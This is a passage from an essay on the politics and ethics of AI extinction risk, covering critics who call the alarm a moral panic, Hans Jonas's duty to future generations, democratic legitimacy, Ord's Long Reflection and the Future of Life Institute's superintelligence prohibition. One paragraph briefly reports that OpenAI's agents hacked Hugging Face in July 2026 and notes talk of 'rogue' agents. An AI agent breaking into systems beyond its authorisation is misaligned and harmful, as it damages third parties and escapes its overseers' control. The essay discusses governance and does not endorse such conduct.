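Loi and colleagues also trace a route from donors to legislators. In 2022 a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich. Heinrich was later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI through a series of "Insight Forums" in 2023 and 2024. This shows access, but to show that present harms were pushed aside, one would need to know what the senators left out. One of the nine forums was about doomsday scenarios, while others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

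*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, November 2026) makes a more ambitious version of the critics' case. It compares alarm about AI to a moral panic, in which the public and the authorities treat some group as a far greater threat than it is. Usually, respectable people panic about outsiders, such as teenage gangs. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that in this case the heads of AI companies spread the alarm themselves, and that its target is an imaginary version of their own product. While the public debates whether a future machine will escape, it neglects questions about who owns the data, who pays for the electricity and who gets the profits.

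They connect this to "AI exceptionalism", the belief that AI is so unlike anything before it that ordinary law doesn't fit. Their example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They say people discussed the unpredictable behaviour of "rogue" agents when they should have asked whether OpenAI had broken its security duties. This is the most useful part of their argument, because it describes how present harms could be pushed aside without anyone losing interest in them. If everyone is discussing why an AI behaved as it did, nobody may ask whether the company responsible for it was negligent.

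Luccioni and LaCroix present no new data, however, and much of what they report counts against their argument. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted the construction of data centres. Families have sued OpenAI for negligence over deaths they blame on ChatGPT. Colorado has passed a law on discrimination by hiring software. These things happened while warnings of extinction were in the news, and protesters have carried pictures of killer robots alongside figures on the water that chatbots use. Luccioni and LaCroix answer that protest against "AI" in general feeds the companies' hype by treating many different technologies as one powerful thing. That may be true of a slogan, but a campaign against a particular data centre has a specific target.

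Neither the survey evidence nor the review of journal articles bears on the critics' claim about legislators. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses an MIT project that scored more than a thousand laws, standards and other documents on AI from 1 to 3 for how thoroughly they cover each of 24 kinds of risk. Better evidence could come from comparing the scores for discrimination or privacy before and after May 2023, when the extinction statement appeared. If coverage of these subjects fell while coverage of catastrophe rose, the critics would have a good case, provided that nothing else explained the change. The American government's preoccupation with China is an obvious rival explanation.

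Even a full set of scores would measure only what legislators wrote. A law can devote several paragraphs to discrimination but provide no money for inspectors. To find out whether fear of extinction had taken resources from people whom AI already harms, researchers would have to track the budgets of the agencies supposed to help those people.

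## Who may decide for people not yet born

Someone who is denied a loan by a biased program can complain to a regulator, sue the bank or vote for a stricter law. A woman born in 2200 can't consent to a decision made today and will have no remedy against it. Yet people alive today will shape her future whether they build dangerous AI or forbid it, and it isn't obvious what gives them the right to do so.

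One view is that competent people should act as trustees for people not yet born. Another is that democratic publics should decide, as they do on other public matters. A third is that the living should decide as little as possible and leave later generations room to choose.

### Jonas and the duty to be afraid

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made the best-known case for acting on behalf of future people. His *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) argued that older moral rules assumed a person's actions reached only neighbours and the near future. "Love thy neighbour", for example, is about somebody alive now. Modern technology has effects that accumulate over centuries and that nobody can undo, so he thought it needed a new kind of rule.

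Kant told people to act only on principles that everyone could follow without contradiction. Making false promises fails this test, because if everyone did so, nobody would believe a promise. Hans Jonas argued that the test can't establish a duty to ensure that future people exist, because there is no contradiction in humanity ending, or in people now alive sacrificing the existence of later generations for their own happiness. He therefore proposed a separate imperative, to act only in ways compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". He addressed it to governments, since private individuals rarely act on that scale.

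Jonas doubted that representative government could obey this imperative, because officials answer only to people with present interests. "The non-existent has no lobby, and the unborn are powerless," he wrote. By the time they can complain, he argued, the culprits will be dead. He asked what force should represent the future, but said that one must first know what insight should represent it. In 1972 he admitted he was stuck on this.

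In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, Hans Jonas proposed a method he called the "heuristics of fear". Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, explains that Jonas thought people discover what they value by imagining its loss. They should therefore imagine the disasters a technology might cause, and give gloomy forecasts priority over cheerful ones. People don't fear for those who will live in 2200 as they would fear for themselves at gunpoint, so they have to cultivate that fear. Jonas also said of alarmists that "to have been wrong may be their merit", because a warning that prevents a disaster will look mistaken afterwards.

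From this Jonas derived a strict rule that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity as a whole. Someone who reasons by expected value would accept a tiny risk of extinction for a large enough benefit, but Jonas would refuse it for any benefit. Refusing a technology can also be a gamble, though. If a government banned research that would have stopped a later plague, it would have gambled with human lives too.

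Jonas then considered who could impose the austerity that he thought an ecological crisis might require. He saw possible advantages in a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". He thought a sobered Marxist state might get people to accept sacrifices more easily than a capitalist democracy. He also discussed Plato's noble lie, a false story that rulers tell for the public's good.

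Critics such as Richard Wolin and Kerry Whiteside have attacked these passages as authoritarian. Dinneen answers that Jonas was applying his own method, describing tyranny as one more disaster to fear so that people would restrain themselves before anyone had to force them. *Hans Jonas’ Vision of Responsible Politics for the Technological Civilization* (2021) argues, more harshly, that Jonas wanted a government that controlled all aspects of life, which liberal democracy could never accept. Dinneen is right that Jonas preferred voluntary change, since he wanted the solution "freely if possible, compelled if necessary". But Jonas also listed tyranny's advantages, which he had no need to do if he only wanted to frighten his readers with it.

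Robert Spaemann, another German philosopher, gave the speech in Jonas's honour when Jonas won the Peace Prize of the German Book Trade. In *Laudatio*, Spaemann (1987) compared the world's riches to capital that the living hold in trust, so that they may spend the interest but not the capital. He also argued that majorities should not decide the conditions of human survival, because a mistake everybody agrees on is still a mistake, and other people will suffer the consequences.

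Yet Spaemann added that nobody has privileged knowledge of those conditions, so people have to discuss them. This defeats the case for a benevolent tyrant, because his subjects could not tell whether he had the right insights. Spaemann also warned that larger plans have larger unforeseen side effects, which counts against any proposal to manage the whole future centrally.

The comparison with a trustee fails in any case. A court can remove a man who manages an orphan's money, and the orphan can demand his accounts when she turns eighteen, but nobody born in 2200 can dismiss a trustee who died in 2080. Jonas took the helpless infant as the model of someone we are responsible for, and Spaemann said that the duty to a child includes helping it to become a partner in discussion. By that standard, a good guardian works towards the day when the child no longer needs him, whereas a government that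 claims to represent the unborn will always have more of them to represent.

### Elections and the distant future

In *The Semi-Future Democracy*, Santos Campos (2024) asks whether a government with short terms can give priority to the distant future without giving up the time limits that make it democratic. He calls this the "democratic temporal puzzle" and introduces it with the oldest surviving Greek law on stone. The law, from the city of Dreros, barred a man who had served as *kosmos*, the chief magistrate, from serving again for ten years. The citizens limited each ruler's time in office, but carved the rule in stone because they expected it to last. Modern democracies also make lasting laws through governments with short terms.

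His example is climate policy. The United States announced in 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, gave formal notice in 2019, and rejoined in February 2021 after a change of president. A country could leave and rejoin a treaty on AI in the same way. Some writers conclude that an authoritarian state would do better, since its rulers needn't worry about the next election.

The available figures suggest that democracies provide better for later generations than autocracies do. Santos Campos reports work by Jamie McQuilkin and Roman Krznaric, who compared an index of how well countries provide for later generations with an index of democracy. Of the 25 countries that provided best for later generations, 21 were democracies. Democracies scored 60 on average, and autocracies 42. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many democracies are also rich, and rich countries can more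 easily afford to plan ahead.

Santos Campos has a deeper objection to this defence of democracy. If good results made a government legitimate, a democracy would lose its right to rule whenever it made a poor decision, and China would gain that right if its environmental record improved enough. He thinks legitimacy also depends on procedures, just as a court wrongs even a guilty man if it convicts him after a rigged trial.

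But it is hard to see which procedure could include people who don't exist. Santos Campos proposes a "backward-looking test", in which we treat ourselves as the future people of the past. We can then ask whether medieval landlords governed us, or whether a dictator in the 1930s represented us when he spoke of his nation's future. Santos Campos finds that his students disagree about such questions, even though they agree that we have duties to future people. The test suggests that words such as "represent" and "govern" may not apply across centuries, and that a politician who says he represents the people of 2200 may be making the same claim as the dictator.

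The American constitution passes the test better than the dictator does. The people who wrote it are long dead, and no living American consented to what they decided in 1787. But Americans have amended it many times and could do so again, so its authority now rests partly on their choice to keep it. Later people who can accept or reject what they inherit can give some of the consent that nobody could ask them for beforehand. A decision can never gain legitimacy this way if they can't reverse it or if it prevents them from existing.

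The political theorist Jonathan White gives a related reason for keeping decisions open. In *In the Long Run* (2024), he argues that democracy depends on people believing in an open future. A party that loses an election can accept defeat because it expects another chance. If its supporters think the election will settle everything, they have much less reason to accept the result. White therefore worries about a politics of deadlines and last chances, in which people feel they have no time to argue or correct mistakes.

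Extinction warnings have this effect when they come with a date. A voter who believes that one more careless government will kill everybody has little reason to wait for the next election. But White's argument also gives supporters of democracy a reason to take the danger seriously, since extinction would close the future more completely than any warning could. We can't tell from White's argument which threat to an open future is greater without an estimate of the danger of extinction.

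Present voters are also judges in their own case. They can take the benefits of a technology and leave the harms to people who can't vote, as they do when they run up public debt. How much this matters depends on the kind of danger. If an AI system killed everyone in 2035, most of its victims would be people alive today, and their votes would be a reasonable way to decide whether to run the risk. If AI instead left humanity comfortable but permanently unable to govern itself, most of the people affected would be unborn. Democratic authorisation is therefore much stronger for an early extinction risk than for other kinds of existential risk.

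### Leaving the choice to later people

Toby Ord hopes to avoid choosing for later generations. In *The Precipice*, he proposes that humanity first reduce existential risk to a low level, which he calls existential security, and only then begin a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion, open to everyone, of what humanity should do with its future. The proposal is appealing because people who disagree about what that future should be can still agree to reduce the risk first.

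Cremer and Kemp reply that the order is circular, because Ord leaves "potential" undefined. Until the Long Reflection has settled what humanity's potential is, nobody can tell whether that potential is safe enough for the reflection to begin. A person also has to hold some values to recognise the dystopias that Ord wants to prevent.

Cremer and Kemp also doubt that anyone can reach safety without settling disputes about values on the way. People who hope that technology will overcome the limits of human biology see a slowdown as a danger, while others see it as a protection. Even the COVID-19 pandemic, a much smaller crisis, brought people's ideas of a good society into conflict. Ord writes that if we steer humanity to safety, "we will have time to think", and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are.

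Cremer and Kemp concede an exception. Almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike would remove many futures that different people consider good. Most people can also agree to avoid extinction, though for different reasons. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born. The circle is therefore much more of a problem for the wider notion of existential risk than for extinction.

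Jonas's method offers a partial way out of the rest of the circle. If people know what they fear before they know what they want, they could list the worst futures without first agreeing on the best. Cremer and Kemp similarly suggest that it may be easier to specify dystopias that most moral theories would reject. But fears differ almost as much as hopes do. Jonas recoiled from abolishing death because a world without death would have to be one without children, who see everything for the first time. Many transhumanists would think it a disaster to refuse to abolish death.

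Keeping options open isn't neutral either, because somebody has to decide which options count. A constitution that forbids slavery for ever takes an option away from later majorities, and hardly anyone regrets this. A world government with cameras in every home might preserve humanity's option to survive, but people could no longer choose to live unwatched. The best version of the idea requires only that later people exist, be able to find out what was done, and be free to change it. This leaves them a great deal to decide, but it still favours people who value self-government over those who don't.

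### A prohibition with two conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, combines elements of all three answers. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is "broad scientific consensus" that development "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Scientists would act as trustees in judging safety, the public would authorise development, and the choice would stay open until both conditions were met.

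The phrase "not lifted before" makes both conditions necessary, but it doesn't commit signatories to lifting the prohibition once they are met. Some might never want to lift it. According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", objections that would remain even if the machines were found to be safe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, by contrast, said that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures.

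The scope of the prohibition is also unclear. Hardin, writing for the institute, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The paragraph accompanying the statement, reproduced in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, describes the companies' goal as AI that significantly outperforms everyone on "essentially all" such tasks. A system that beat every human at two-thirds of them would meet the first description but not the second. Schmitt would have pointed out that whoever ruled on such a system would hold a good deal of power.

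No one has the job of certifying the scientific consensus. An international panel could do it, as one does for climate science, or national academies could, but the people who know most about the newest systems often work for the companies that want to sell them. The condition also requires scientists to agree that development "will be done" safely, which depends on how companies and governments behave as well as on whether a safe design exists. Experts on neural networks have no special knowledge of whether a company that is falling behind its competitors will skip its tests.

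"Buy-in" is an odd word for the public's role because it is weaker than consent. An employer who has already decided to move the office may still seek buy-in from the staff. The signatories don't specify a vote, a majority or a way for the public to change its mind later.

The institute's leaders have claimed more than their own poll supports. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But people who didn't choose the status quo may have no opinion, or may want a faster race with a few more rules. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that the developers had never asked humanity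 whether this was acceptable, and that "we did", but the institute had polled only Americans, who make up about 4% of humanity.

Different ways of counting the public can produce opposite answers. Suppose that the world consisted of three countries, and that people voted on whether to permit superintelligence:

| Country | Population | In favour | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 million | 80% | 48 million |
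| B | 30 million | 40% | 12 million |
| C | 10 million | 20% | 2 million |
| All three | 100 million | 62% | 62 million |

If all voters were counted together, a clear majority would lift the prohibition. If each country had one vote, the prohibition would stand by two to one. If the laboratories were all in country A and only its citizens voted, 80% would favour lifting it, and the people of countries B and C would bear the risk without a say. *The perpetual technological cage* is by a signatory of the statement, who signed because he thinks that without a global consensus everybody would share the risks but not the gains. This is a good reason to count everyone, but the statement doesn't require it.

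None of these counts includes the unborn, so it matters which decisions later generations could reverse. If people prohibit superintelligence in 2027, their grandchildren can repeal the prohibition, but if people permit it and it kills everyone, nobody will be left to repeal anything. This is the strongest argument for prohibiting first, as the signatories propose. But a prohibition also does irreversible harm. Someone who dies in 2040 of a disease that a safe superintelligence would have cured doesn't benefit when his grandchildren lift the ban. Inspectors and officials who enforce a ban for fifty years may also become hard to dismiss.

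A simple comparison shows when waiting is worth its price. Let *q* be the chance that a superintelligence built now would cause extinction, *L* the loss if it did, and *B* the benefit if it were safe. Suppose that waiting a generation costs *D* in delayed benefits, but reveals whether the machine is safe, so that later people build it only if it is. Building now has an expected value of

(1 − *q*)*B* − *qL*,

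and waiting has an expected value of

(1 − *q*)(*B* − *D*).

Waiting is better if *qL* > (1 − *q*)*D*. The benefit *B* drops out because later people can still have it. If *q* is 5%, *L* is 100 and *D* is 4, the two sides are 5 and 3.8, so waiting is better. If *D* is 6, the right-hand side is 5.7, so building now is better. Enthusiasts who stress how wonderful superintelligence would be are therefore giving a reason to build it eventually, but to justify building it now, they have to show that the delay itself would cause a large loss.

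The result depends on people learning something while they wait. If they don't, the next generation faces the same gamble, and the delay's only effect is a loss of *D*. A prohibition that stopped safety research would defeat its own purpose, since scientists could never reach the consensus needed to lift it. Yoshua Bengio, one of the signatories, said that scientists must determine how to design systems that are incapable of harming people, so he evidently expects the research to continue. Someone would also have to certify where such research ends and forbidden development begins.

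### Seats for the unborn

Several countries have given future generations an official spokesman. In 2001 Israel's parliament created a commissioner who could comment on bills, but it let the office lapse after one five-year term. Hungary appointed an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and made the post part of a general ombudsman's office a few years later. Wales has had a commissioner since 2016, who can advise and criticise public bodies but can't overrule them. In 2019 the Welsh government dropped a motorway scheme that the commissioner had opposed, although the cost also counted against it.

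These offices lasted only as long as sitting politicians tolerated them. Supporters of trusteeship will see this as a great weakness, but it also keeps a spokesman for future people from becoming a guardian whom nobody can dismiss. Giving him more power would raise the question of how many votes future people deserve. If a parliament gave the hundred trillion people who may yet be born the same weight per person as the living, the living would have about one seat in 12,500, and whoever represented the unborn would govern alone. A democracy can therefore give future people a voice, but it would stop being a democracy if it gave them votes in proportion to their numbers.

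Another approach is a citizens' assembly, in which organisers choose ordinary people by lot, give them time to question experts, and ask them for recommendations. An assembly would test the second condition in the statement better than a poll, because its members would know what they were being asked to accept. They also don't have to win an election, which removes one reason for thinking only a few years ahead. But they still belong to the present generation, and nothing guarantees that they will care more about the year 2200 than other citizens do.

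There is little experience of involving the public in decisions about AI. In 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, brought together sixty residents chosen by lot to discuss AI over several weekends. Their recommendations were not binding. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. This showed that a company can turn public opinions into instructions for a model, but the participants had no say over whether the company should build a more powerful one.
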